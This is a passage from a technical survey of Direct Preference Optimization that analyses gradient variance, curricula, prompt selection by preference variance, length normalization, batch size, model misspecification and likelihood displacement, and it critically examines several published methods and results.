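The first term is large when pairs pull the parameters in different directions, and the second is large when some pairs count for much more than others. Li and colleagues omit the constant $\beta^2$. Their appendix also includes a third term, which they drop, but under independence the first two terms are exact without it.

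Suppose a model has one parameter, $g$ is 3 or −1 with equal probability, and $w$ is 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability. The directional term is 0.25 × 4 = 1 and the weighting term is 0.04 × 5 = 0.2, so five sixths of the variance comes from the direction. At the start of training, every weight is exactly 0.5, so all of the variance comes from the direction until the margins spread out.

The factor $\beta^2$ makes raw variances hard to compare between training runs with different $\beta$. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with $\beta$ between 0.0005 and 0.01 and found that the size of the first gradient was proportional to $\beta$ to within about 2%. Halving $\beta$ cuts the initial variance to a quarter, but it also halves the average gradient, so the batch's noise relative to its signal is unchanged.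 A lower variance or a smaller gradient norm is therefore an improvement only if the average gradient has not shrunk with it.

The independence assumption is doubtful in principle, because the weight and the direction both depend on the same two responses. Li and colleagues justify it by measuring the difficulty of each pair in two ways and finding that the measures are nearly uncorrelated (0.12 on one dataset and 0.08 on another). The independence of the weight and direction doesn't strictly follow from this, but they also report that the neglected covariance terms came to less than 8% of the total variance in their experiments.

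### Ordering pairs by difficulty

To measure a prompt's complexity, Li and colleagues have the fine-tuned model write 10 responses to it. A separate model, Llama-2-7B, computes the perplexity of each response, which is the exponential of its average negative log-probability per token. Prompt complexity is the standard deviation of the 10 perplexities, so a prompt counts as complex if some responses to it are much more predictable than others. On 500 prompts, the measure had a rank correlation of 0.68 with people's ratings of complexity. The other measure, pairwise distinguishability, is the gap between the quality scores that a judge model gives the two responses in a pair.

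Li and colleagues argue that complex prompts mainly increase the directional variance, while pairs of similar quality mainly increase the weighting variance. The second claim is weaker, because similar responses should have margins near zero, where the weight is near 0.5. Margins between −0.5 and 0.5 give weights from 0.62 to 0.38, a much narrower range than the swings between 0 and 1 that they describe.

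The decomposition was tested on an ordinary DPO model trained on UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 pairs labeled using GPT-4's quality scores. The pairs were sorted into a three-by-three grid by prompt complexity and distinguishability. The variance of the gradient norm was 2.7 to 3.2 times as high for the most complex prompts as for the simplest. It rose by a factor of 1.7 to 2.0 along the distinguishability axis and differed by a factor of 5.4 between the extreme corners of the grid.

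In these figures, the variance is highest in the columns labeled "high" distinguishability. This agrees with the theory only if the labels refer to difficulty ranks, where a high rank means similar responses. If they refer to the quality gap itself, the result contradicts the theory. The figures also measure the variance of the gradient's norm rather than of the gradient itself, so they miss differences in direction. Two pairs whose gradients are equal in size but opposite in direction have the same norm.

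As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose curriculum learning, which presents easy examples before hard ones. Their best fixed order moves diagonally through the grid, from simple prompts with clear preferences to complex prompts with close ones. In a self-paced version, the order depends on where the validation loss is falling fastest. A control run used the same nine stages but assigned pairs to them at random. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, averaged over five seeds. MT-Bench rates conversations out of 10, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 give the percentage of prompts on which a judge model prefers the trained model's response to a fixed competitor's.

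| Order of the pairs | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 8.15 | 35.2 | 28.6 |
| Random stages | 8.08 | 34.5 | 27.8 |
| By prompt complexity only | 8.12 | 35.9 | 29.3 |
| By distinguishability only | 8.28 | 38.5 | 32.1 |
| By both, diagonally | 8.48 | 41.2 | 35.1 |
| By both, self-paced | 8.52 | 41.8 | 35.6 |

The gain from using both measures is well beyond chance, since the standard deviations are about 0.05 on MT-Bench and one point or less on the other two benchmarks. Llama-3-70B also improved, with its Arena-Hard score rising from 48.5 to 53.2. Training in random stages did slightly worse than ordinary DPO, so the benefit comes from the order rather than from training in stages.

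Lower gradient variance is a less convincing explanation. Prompt complexity had the stronger association with gradient variance, yet ordering by prompt complexity alone barely helped. Li and colleagues also did not measure gradient variance during the ordered runs. They report that the variance of the loss was about three times as high with the pairs in random order, but a loss can be smoother simply because neighboring batches are similar in difficulty.

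A curriculum also changes the expected gradient at each stage. In the first stage, it is the average gradient over easy pairs, which is a biased estimate of the average over the whole dataset. If the parameters were fixed, these biases would cancel over a full pass, but the parameters change, and the early pairs affect where the later ones start from. Stratified sampling, which draws every batch in fixed proportions from all nine cells, would be a cleaner way to reduce variance because it removes the variance between cells without changing the expected gradient. However, it would also remove the ordering, which is apparently what helps.

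### Preference variance and the choice of prompts

Some prompts teach a model more than others. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, try to identify them with a quantity called preference variance, or PVar. For a prompt $x$, it is the variance of the Bradley-Terry preference probability over pairs of responses that the policy might write:

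$$\mathrm{PVar}[x] = \mathrm{Var}_{y_i, y_j \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y_i) - r(x,y_j)\big)\big].$$

The mean is always 0.5, since each pair can occur in either order, and the variance can't exceed 0.25. If all responses to a prompt have the same reward, PVar is zero. If half of them have a reward 3 higher than the other half, half of the random pairs are ties and the rest have probabilities of 0.95 or 0.05, which gives a PVar of about 0.10. The prompt "Are you an AI assistant?" has low PVar because nearly all responses to it are equally good. A request for help with hacking a computer has high PVar because some responses comply and others refuse.

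PVar measures how strongly preferences differ among the responses to one prompt, and DPO learns from strong preferences. PVar is easily confused with gradient variance, which is noise.

Guo and colleagues' main theorem is an upper bound on the gradient for one prompt:

$$\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x)\| \le 8\,\beta\, L\,\gamma \cdot \mathrm{PVar}_\theta[x]^{1/3}.$$

Here $L$ is the maximum response length, $\gamma$ limits how fast the network's outputs can change with its parameters, and the rewards inside $\mathrm{PVar}_\theta$ are the policy's implicit rewards. The proof separates response pairs whose preference probability is within a distance $c$ of 0.5 from the rest. The pairs within $c$ contribute at most $4\beta L\gamma c$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the rest make up at most a fraction $\mathrm{PVar}/c^2$ of all pairs, so they contribute at most $4\beta L\gamma\,\mathrm{PVar}/c^2$.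 The sum is smallest at $c = (2\,\mathrm{PVar})^{1/3}$, which gives a constant of 7.56, rounded up to 8.

Taken literally, the bound fails on the first step of training, when all implicit rewards are zero. PVar is then zero for every prompt, so the bound implies a zero gradient. But the weight is 0.5, and the first gradients that Kruzhilov measured were not zero. The bound fails here because its proof draws both responses from the policy and ignores which one the labeler preferred. Every pair therefore occurs equally often in both orders, and at the start of training their gradients cancel.

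Including the labels gives a more useful result. Suppose labelers prefer response A to response B with probability $q$, while the implicit rewards predict a probability $p$. Averaged over possible labels, the gradient for this pair is

$$-\beta\,(q - p)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(A\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(B\mid x)\big].$$

At the start of training, $p$ is 0.5, so the expected gradient is proportional to $q - 0.5$, and the average of $(q-0.5)^2$ over response pairs is PVar computed from the labelers' preferences. Guo and colleagues estimate something close to this by generating five responses per prompt and scoring them with a separate reward model. Their second theorem connects this estimate to the first bound through error terms for the reward model and for the policy's drift. However, a disagreement of only 0.125 between the implicit reward and the reward model on a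 single response adds 0.25, which is the largest value PVar can take.

When PVar is low, the signal is small but the noise is not. A pair's label pushes the parameters in one of two opposite directions, with the same initial force whatever the value of $q$. If $q$ is 0.95, the variance of that push over possible labels is about 0.23 times its squared mean. If $q$ is 0.55, the ratio is 99, so about 99 independent labels would have to be averaged to reduce the noise to the size of the signal. Dropping prompts with low PVar therefore removes pairs that contribute mostly noise.

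Guo and colleagues tested this by training on the half of the prompts with the highest PVar, a random half, or the half with the lowest. The preferred and rejected responses were the ones with the highest and lowest reward-model scores. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the win rates after correction for response length were:

| Model and prompts | Top half | Random half | Bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 36.2 | 34.9 | 34.8 |
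| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Chatbot Arena | 36.2 | 33.6 | 32.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, UltraFeedback | 31.2 | 31.0 | 30.1 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Chatbot Arena | 32.5 | 29.1 | 28.2 |

The standard errors are between 1 and 2 points, so most single comparisons are inconclusive, but the top half came first every time. It also came first in all four cases on Arena-Hard, where it beat the random half by 1.2 to 2.4 points. In six further comparisons, selecting prompts by PVar gave uncorrected win rates 1 to 2 points higher than a common alternative, which picks the prompts with the largest reward gap between any two responses. The advantage was 1.0 and 1.5 points with a 1-billion-parameter reward model, and 2.0 and 1.4 points with an 8-billion-parameter one. This does not support Guo and colleagues' claim that the advantage widens when the reward model is small and unreliable.

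For their best-known result, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback's original labels, using only the 10% of prompts with the highest PVar. (They describe these labels as human annotations, but GPT-4 produced them.) The model won 37.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, while training on the full dataset gave 36.4% at the end and 36.5% at the best checkpoint. With the length correction, the scores were 34.3% and 32.5%, and on Arena-Hard they were 30.3% and 28.8%. Given the standard errors, the two models are about equally good, which is still impressive for a tenth of the data. The experiment lacks a run on a random 10% of prompts, so it is unclear how much of the result is due to PVar and how much to UltraFeedback containing more pairs than the model needs.

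Selecting prompts by PVar also changes the training objective. The expected gradient becomes an average over high-PVar prompts, which a developer who cares about low-PVar prompts may not want.

### When a few pairs dominate the batch

The weight was meant to direct training toward pairs that the policy gets wrong, but later in training it can let a few of those pairs dominate a batch's gradient. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, tracked the squared gradient norm of each pair while training Pythia-2.8B with DPO for three epochs on safety preferences. As training went on, the top 30% of pairs in each batch made up a growing share of the batch's total squared norm, while accuracy on held-out preferences stagnated or fell.

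This follows from the weights. If the policy orders most pairs correctly and the rest incorrectly, all with a margin of at least $m$, each wrongly ordered pair has at least $e^{m}$ times the weight of a correctly ordered one, and at least $e^{2m}$ times the squared gradient norm if their directions have the same norm. When $m = 2$ and 10% of pairs are in the wrong order, that 10% has at least six times the total squared norm of the other 90%, so the batch behaves like a much smaller one.

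CompassDPO limits the influence of such pairs in two ways. After the first 30% of training, it blends the loss of a few strongly misordered pairs with the loss they would have if their labels were swapped. It also lowers the highest losses in each batch partway toward a threshold. On the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, the method raised the win rate of Llama-3.2-3B from 73.7% to 85.5%, as judged by GPT-4.1 mini.

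Both changes alter the expected gradient, so the improvement can't be attributed to variance reduction alone. Some of the dominant pairs have wrong labels, and discounting them corrects an error in the target. Others are hard but correct, and their large gradients helped the model learn. When the team discarded the high-loss pairs entirely, safety improved slightly, but the model scored lower on tests of knowledge and conversation and refused more harmless requests.

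### Balancing the two responses in a pair

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, attribute DPO's weaknesses to an imbalance within each pair. They differentiate the loss with respect to $p_w$ and $p_l$, the policy's probabilities of the preferred and the rejected response, and obtain

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial p_w}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial p_l} = -\frac{p_l}{p_w}.$$

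If the preferred response is 20 times as probable as the rejected one, the derivative for the rejected response is 20 times as large as the derivative for the preferred one. Ma and colleagues conclude that DPO focuses too much on reducing the probability of rejected responses.

This conclusion depends on the choice of variables. Training adjusts parameters, not probabilities, and a change in a parameter moves a probability in proportion to that probability, which cancels the ratio exactly. In the gradient that training uses, both log-probability gradients have the same coefficient, $\beta w$. The imbalance is also reversed in the worked example of the previous section, where the preferred response was about 1,100 times less probable than the rejected one, so by this measure DPO would concentrate on the preferred response. Ma and colleagues also argue that the imbalance makes updates noisier,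 but the variance in their proof is the spread of the total push across different responses, not the scatter of the gradient from batch to batch.

Their remedy, Balanced-DPO, multiplies the log-ratios of the preferred and the rejected response, here $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$, by different factors:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\lambda\rho_w - (1-\lambda)\rho_l]\big), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\log p_l}{\log p_w + \log p_l}.$$

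Because log-probabilities are negative, the more probable response gets the larger factor. With log-probabilities of −41 for the preferred response and −48 for the rejected one, the factors are 0.54 and 0.46.

Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on SafeRLHF data. Balanced-DPO raised the model's safety rate from 68.2% to 86.2% and its average helpfulness reward from −0.69 to 0.78. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the safety rate rose from 78.3% to 81.9%, with little change in helpfulness. They report no repeated runs or gradient variances. A simpler version, which multiplied only the preferred response's gradient and left the loss value unchanged, was the best method on a toy problem with 20 prompts and 20 responses. On real data, it was unstable, with sudden jumps in validation loss, when the multiplier could go below 1 as well as above it.

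The gains are large enough to take seriously even if the explanation is wrong, and there are two other possible explanations. First, Balanced-DPO roughly halves $\beta$, because its two factors add up to 1, whereas ordinary DPO multiplies each log-ratio by 1. Second, it corrects for length. If every token has about the same probability, a response's log-probability is proportional to its length, so the factors for responses of 100 and 300 tokens are 0.75 and 0.25. These are inversely proportional to length, as they would be if the method divided each log-ratio by the response's number of tokens. Either change moves the minimum of the loss, so Balanced-DPO has a different target from DPO.

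### Response length

The gradient of a response's log-probability is the sum of the gradients of its tokens' log-probabilities. If the policy itself wrote the response, these token gradients are uncorrelated and have a mean of zero, because the next-token probabilities always add up to 1. The expected squared norm of the sum is therefore the sum of the expected squared norms and grows in proportion to length, so a 400-token response has about four times the squared gradient norm of a 100-token response. Stored responses from another model may not follow this rule exactly, and the squared norm grows faster if their token gradients point in similar directions.

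*VL Norm* (2025) confirms the proportional growth with measurements from reinforcement learning, not DPO. In the last layer's attention matrices, the squared deviation of a response's gradient from the mean rose in proportion to the response's length. DPO's direction term contains the same log-probability gradients, so a batch with a few very long responses should have a noisier gradient than a typical batch of the same size.

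Length also affects the weight. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token in both responses by 0.01. A preferred response of 300 tokens then has a log-ratio of 3, and a rejected response of 100 tokens has a log-ratio of 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 0.2, even though the policy has learned nothing about which response is better. *Limite 1B* gives this as the reason for length normalization, which replaces each summed log-ratio with its average per token. In the example, both averages are 0.01, so the margin is zero.

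Normalization, however, makes short responses noisier than long ones. Dividing a sum of $m$ uncorrelated terms by $m$ divides its squared norm by $m^2$, so a squared norm that was proportional to $m$ becomes proportional to $1/m$. The 400-token response had four times the squared norm of the 100-token response before normalization, and has a quarter of it afterwards. Dividing by the square root of the length instead would equalize the two, but would leave part of the length effect in the margin.

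The effect on model quality depends on the setting. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes length-normalized DPO as more stable during fine-tuning and less sensitive to hyperparameters, with more concise responses. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports less favorable results from adding normalization to a method that weights tokens by importance. The normalized version won 55.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, against 44.7% for ordinary DPO, but 44.6% on Arena-Hard, against 54.0% for ordinary DPO. The paper notes that normalization effectively lowers $\beta$, which may account for part of the difference. *Limite 1B* uses a $\beta$ of 5 with normalization, which corresponds to 0.02 without it for responses of 250 tokens.

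Averaging over tokens can also keep other corrections from becoming too large. *AdaDPO* (2026) rebalances the two responses with a ratio of their probabilities relative to the reference policy. If the log-ratios of two 300-token responses differ by 0.05 per token, the full ratio is $e^{15}$, or more than three million, and the method has to clip it. The per-token ratio is only 1.05. *AdaDPO* uses the per-token ratio in its main experiments because it makes training smoother.

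Length normalization changes the training objective, and its effect on the variance is incidental. It alters which pairs have a margin of zero and how far the policy moves on pairs of different lengths, and a developer should decide whether to use it based on those effects.

### Larger batches and more pairs per prompt

The simplest way to reduce the noise without changing the expected gradient is to use a larger batch. How large it should be depends on the noise scale, which can be estimated from gradient norms. If $\mu$ is the true gradient and $V$ the variance per pair, the expected squared norm of the gradient for a batch of size $B$ is $\|\mu\|^2 + V/B$, so measurements at two batch sizes are enough to estimate both $\|\mu\|^2$ and $V$. *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) gives a fuller definition of the noise scale, which weights noise more heavily in directions where the loss curves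 sharply.

Direct measurements of this noise in DPO are hard to find, and the nearest evidence comes from PPO. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked the norm of the policy gradient for batches of 256 to 2,048 responses. The norm fell as the batch size to the power −0.471, so quadrupling the batch almost halved it. The exponent would be −0.5 if the gradient were pure noise and zero if it had no noise, so most of the PPO gradient was noise even with 2,048 responses. DPO typically uses much smaller batches, of 32 or 64 pairs, but the two methods are only loosely comparable because PPO multiplies its gradients by estimated rewards and DPO does not.

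The one batch-size experiment on DPO itself comes from Liu and colleagues' CompassDPO work. They trained Llama-3.2-3B with several batch sizes, and ordinary DPO tended to produce less safe models as the batches grew. They suggest that larger batches mix more conflicting preferences. However, averaging over more independent pairs can't increase the variance of the gradient estimate, and a simpler explanation is that larger batches leave fewer updates. Their standard setup is a single pass over 26,900 pairs at a fixed learning rate. A batch size of 32 gives about 840 updates and a batch size of 128 only about 210, so the model trains less unless the learning rate rises with the batch size. CompassDPO itself did not show the same decline, so fewer updates may not fully explain the result.

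When a dataset has several responses per prompt, ordinary DPO would pick one preferred and one rejected response at random. *GroupDPO* (2026) instead averages the gradient over all such pairs for the prompt. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged and removes exactly the variance that came from the random choice of pair. In its experiments, the gradient norms were lower and steadier than with random pairs.

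When a prompt has two preferred and two rejected responses, averaging over all pairs requires processing four responses. Ordinary DPO could instead process one pair from each of two prompts. At the start of training, when all weights are equal, averaging over the four possible pairs halves the variance within a prompt relative to using a single pair, but leaves the variance between prompts unchanged, whereas using two pairs from different prompts halves both. Averaging over all pairs is therefore most useful when prompts are scarce and each one already has several labelled responses.

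## Systematic errors in what DPO learns

Larger batches bring a DPO gradient closer to its average, and following the average gradient leads toward the minimum of the expected loss. But the policy at that minimum may not be the one we want. This error is a bias, so increasing the batch size doesn't remove it. Some biases come from wrong labels and outdated responses, which the next section covers. Others remain even when the labels are correct and the responses are up to date.

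### Preferences that no reward can reproduce

Suppose people prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 60%. This can happen even if no individual has circular preferences. For example, if three equally large groups rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB, and people follow their own group's ranking in 80% of comparisons, each of the pooled preferences is exactly 60%.

In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a preference equal the difference between two rewards. These differences add up to zero around a cycle, since $(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0$. But if A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, each 60% of the time, then each preference has log-odds of $\ln(60/40) \approx 0.405$. These add up to 1.22, so no set of rewards can reproduce them. If all three comparisons are equally common, the best fit gives every response the same reward and predicts 50%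 for each comparison. Individual pairs still produce gradients with a weight of 0.5, but these cancel on average, so the gradient at the best fit is pure noise.

Some policies are more accurate than the best fit. A policy whose implicit rewards ranked A above B above C would agree with the majority in two of the three comparisons and with 53.3% of individual labels, compared with 50% for the best fit.

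To measure how far preferences depart from Bradley-Terry, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, use a quantity called triangle-curl. If $f^*(y,y')$ is the log-odds that people prefer $y$ to $y'$, triangle-curl is the average squared sum around a triangle of randomly drawn responses:

$$\mathcal{I} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f^*(y_1,y_2) + f^*(y_2,y_3) + f^*(y_3,y_1)\big)^2\Big].$$

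They prove that it is zero exactly when the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model. It can be positive even when the preferences contain no cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60% of the time, the ranking is consistent, but under Bradley-Terry the first two rates imply that A beats C 69% of the time. The best fit predicts about 57% for the first two comparisons and 63% for the third.

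Triangle-curl also limits how well DPO can do. With a flexible enough network, the lowest loss DPO can reach exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most $\mathcal{I}/24$. In the 60% cycle, the sum is nonzero only when three random draws from A, B and C are all different, which happens in 2/9 of cases, so $\mathcal{I}$ is 0.33 and the bound is 0.0137. The true excess is 0.0134, very close to the bound. Wills and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the excess when neither the true nor the predicted probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so a larger network can't remove the error.

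Their finite-sample result applies to a network trained on $n$ pairs. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the excess loss is at most

$$\underbrace{\varepsilon_{\text{net}}}_{\text{network too small}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{24}\,\mathcal{I}}_{\text{not Bradley-Terry}} + \underbrace{8\,\mathfrak{R}_n + 2M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2n}}}_{\text{finite dataset}}.$$

$\mathfrak{R}_n$ measures how well the network could fit random labels, and $M$ is the largest possible loss on one pair. A larger network reduces the first term but can increase $\mathfrak{R}_n$. If rewards stay between −1 and 1, $M$ is 2.13, and with 60,000 pairs and 95% confidence the last term is 0.024. That is more than the 0.0137 due to the cycle, so the guarantee is loose for datasets of ordinary size. The guarantee does not include the batch size, and it covers simple feed-forward networks that score whole responses,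 which are much easier to analyze than language models.

The reward model in RLHF has the same limitation, because it assigns each response a single number. A later section describes a remedy that adds a second preference model.

### Policies that cannot express the reward

Even if preferences fit Bradley-Terry perfectly, the policy may have no parameter setting whose implicit rewards match the true ones. RLHF with an accurate reward model then looks for the best policy among those available. DPO looks for the available implicit reward that best predicts the comparisons, which can be a different policy. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that with unlimited data DPO chooses the implicit reward $r$ that minimizes

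$$\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^*_{ij}\,\|\,P_{ij}(r)\big),$$

where $P^*_{ij}$ is the true probability that people prefer response $i$ to response $j$, $P_{ij}(r)$ is the predicted one, and $n_{ij}$ is the number of times that the dataset compares them. If some $r$ fits every pair, the counts do not matter. Otherwise they determine which pairs DPO fits well and which it sacrifices.

Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter $\theta$ and gives them probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, starting from $\theta = 0$. Apart from a shared constant, the implicit rewards are $\beta\theta$, $-\beta\theta$ and 0, so the policy can't raise A and B above C at the same time. If nearly all pairs compare A with C, DPO fits that gap of 1 by making $\theta$ positive, which lowers the probability of B, the best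 response. With $\beta = 1$, the results are:

| Policy | A (reward 2) | B (reward 3) | C (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs A against C | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each pair | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

DPO moves in the wrong direction when comparisons of A against C make up more than about 65% of the data and the other two comparisons are equally common. The example assumes unlimited data and exact minimization, and its reference policy gives all three responses the same probability, so neither noise nor poor coverage causes the error.

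AuxDPO, proposed by Gopalan and colleagues as a remedy, uses the fact that part of the reward doesn't affect which available policy is best. In the example, a small change in $\theta$ moves probability between A and B and barely affects C. When $\beta$ is large, RLHF therefore depends only on the difference between the rewards of A and B. The rewards (2, 3, 1) are the sum of (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the policy can express, and (2.5, 2.5, 1), which has no effect on the best $\theta$. AuxDPO adds a trainable offset to each implicit reward and penalizes offsets that would affect the policy. The offsets account for the second part, and training gives $\theta = -0.5/\beta$, as RLHF would.

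The practical version of AuxDPO has two offsets per training pair, usually far fewer than the model has parameters. The log-probability gradients of the training responses are then likely to be linearly independent. If they are, only zero offsets satisfy the constraint exactly, and AuxDPO with those offsets is the same as DPO. Any benefit over DPO must then come from the penalty being soft, which allows offsets that don't satisfy the constraint exactly.

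The reported benefit is large, however. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The base model answered 25.4% correctly, the DPO model 27.1% and the AuxDPO model 39.3%. When they trained on part of MMLU-Pro, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. These scores show that AuxDPO helps on this benchmark, but they don't show that misspecification caused DPO's lower scores.

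The reward model can be limited too, and then DPO may have the advantage. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the two methods with unlimited data, measuring each policy by the RLHF objective with the true reward:

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the optimum | Equal | DPO at least as good |
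| Policy cannot | RLHF at least as good | Either can be better |

When only the policy is limited, online DPO does not always close the gap with RLHF. When the policy and reward model are limited in the same way, RLHF and ordinary DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both. Experiments with GPT-2-large on safety preferences agreed with the theory. RLHF did better when half of the policy's layers were frozen and it used the true reward, while DPO did better with a full policy and a weak reward model.

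Shi and colleagues argue that the policy is more likely to be the limited model because its task is harder. A reward model only scores finished responses, while a policy has to choose each token based on the value of all its possible continuations, and that value depends on the reference policy as well as the reward. In a two-token task where only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward for the first token, they prove that a reward model's squared error can shrink as $k \log d / n$, while DPO's shrinks only as $d/n$. With 1,000 features of which 20 matter, DPO would need about seven times as much data to reach the same error, ignoring constants.

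Achieving that rate, though, requires searching over sets of $k$ features, which is impractical when $d$ is large. For a practical estimator, the guarantee is only $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. The proof that DPO can't beat $d/n$ applies when $n$ is at least about $d^2$, and at that size the practical guarantee is weaker than $d/n$. Shi and colleagues also cite the 2023 sentiment experiment as a case where DPO won because the reward model was weak, but DPO beat PPO there even when PPO had the true reward.

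### Whether DPO and RLHF have the same optimum

According to Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, the two methods are equivalent only if the reference policy is good enough. Their argument concerns the gap $\delta = \log\pi(y_w \mid x) - \log\pi(y_l \mid x)$, which is positive when the preferred response is the more probable one. For the best RLHF policy,

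$$\delta^* = \delta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

If the reference policy strongly favors the rejected response, $\delta^*$ can be negative. Suppose people prefer $y_w$ 70% of the time, $\beta$ is 0.1 and $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ is −10 nats (units of natural logarithm), so the rejected response starts out 22,000 times as probable. The reward gap is $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847$. Dividing it by $\beta$ gives a shift of 8.5 nats, which raises the log-probability gap to −1.5, so the rejected response is still 4.6 times as probable as the preferred one.

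Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF have different objectives in such cases. They accept in an appendix that the substitution in DPO's derivation is valid whatever the sign of $\delta^*$. Their remaining argument is that DPO's loss on a pair always falls as the gap grows, so DPO's optimum is an infinite gap, while RLHF's is a gap of −1.5.

That is true of a single label. But if people prefer $y_w$ 70% of the time, 30% of the labels favor the other response, and the expected loss is

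$$-0.7\log\sigma(\Delta) - 0.3\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

This is smallest where $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.7$, at a margin of 0.847. At that margin the gap has shifted by 8.5 nats, the same shift as in RLHF. The two methods have the same optimum, so if that optimum is bad, the cause is the KL-penalized objective. Reducing $\beta$ to 0.05 doubles the shift to 16.9 nats and makes the preferred response more probable than the dispreferred one.

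A negative gap may not be a fault, because longer responses are less probable however good they are. At a probability of 0.5 per token, 200 extra tokens lower a response's log-probability by 139 nats. Yang and colleagues report that the gap stays negative for 45.5% of pairs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but the reference gaps had a standard deviation of 47 nats, and length probably accounts for much of that spread. The average reward correction was only 0.20 nats, which at $\beta = 0.1$ implies that people prefer the better response just 50.5% of the time, so the rewards were probably not on the Bradley-Terry scale.

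Their remedy, constrained preference optimization (CPO), subtracts a positive amount from the margin inside the loss, so that the policy has to move further. On AlpacaEval 2.0, it raised the length-corrected win rate from 25.1% to 26.6%, and on Arena-Hard it scored 32.6% against DPO's 28.9%. The advantage was much larger when they first made the reference policy worse by fine-tuning it on rejected responses. When they used 20% of the dataset for this, CPO's length-corrected win rate was 27.6% and DPO's was 17.2%.

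The gains do not confirm the diagnosis. Replacing negative reference gaps with zero is a simpler fix that directly removes the supposed cause, yet it scored 23.9% where CPO scored 34.0% (with a newer judge model). Demanding a larger margin also resembles lowering $\beta$, so DPO with a smaller $\beta$ would be a useful comparison. The published formula for the subtracted amount is puzzling because it contains the reciprocals of the two response probabilities. For a log-probability of −50, the reciprocal is about $5 \times 10^{21}$, so the experiments presumably used a rescaled version.

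### How the preferred response can become less likely

DPO's loss falls whenever the margin grows, even if both responses become less probable. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the preferred responses become less probable on average while the loss decreases. The probability they give up must go to other responses, and DPO's loss doesn't restrict which ones.

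Displacement occurs because responses share parameters. If every response had its own parameter, a gradient step on one pair would always make the preferred response more probable. Suppose a model answers "No" with probability 85%, "Yes" with 10% and "Never" with 5%, and training can change only one number, which represents agreement. Raising that number by 1 changes the scores that determine the probabilities by +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" raises the number, since this lowers the score of "Never" more than that of "No". After an increase of 2, "No" is 126 times as probable as "Never", up from 17, and the loss has fallen. But the model now answers "Yes" 86% of the time and "No" only 13%.

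Razin and colleagues observed the same effect in real models trained on a single prompt with one-word responses. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability. Some displacement is harmless, though. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants of "Yes" with different capitalization or spacing.

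In a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Probability had moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers.

Their analysis traces displacement to pairs whose two responses look alike to the model. A model represents the text before each token as a vector, its hidden embedding. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of these vectors over the preferred and the rejected response, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

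$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2.$$

A high score means that the two responses are so similar to the model that raising the probability of one interferes with lowering the probability of the other. Removing pairs with high scores prevented the fall in refusals and worked better than adding a loss term that directly raises the preferred response's probability. Averaging the gradient over more pairs of the same kind would not help, because the average gradient itself causes the displacement.

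### Margins without a limit, and the squared-loss reply

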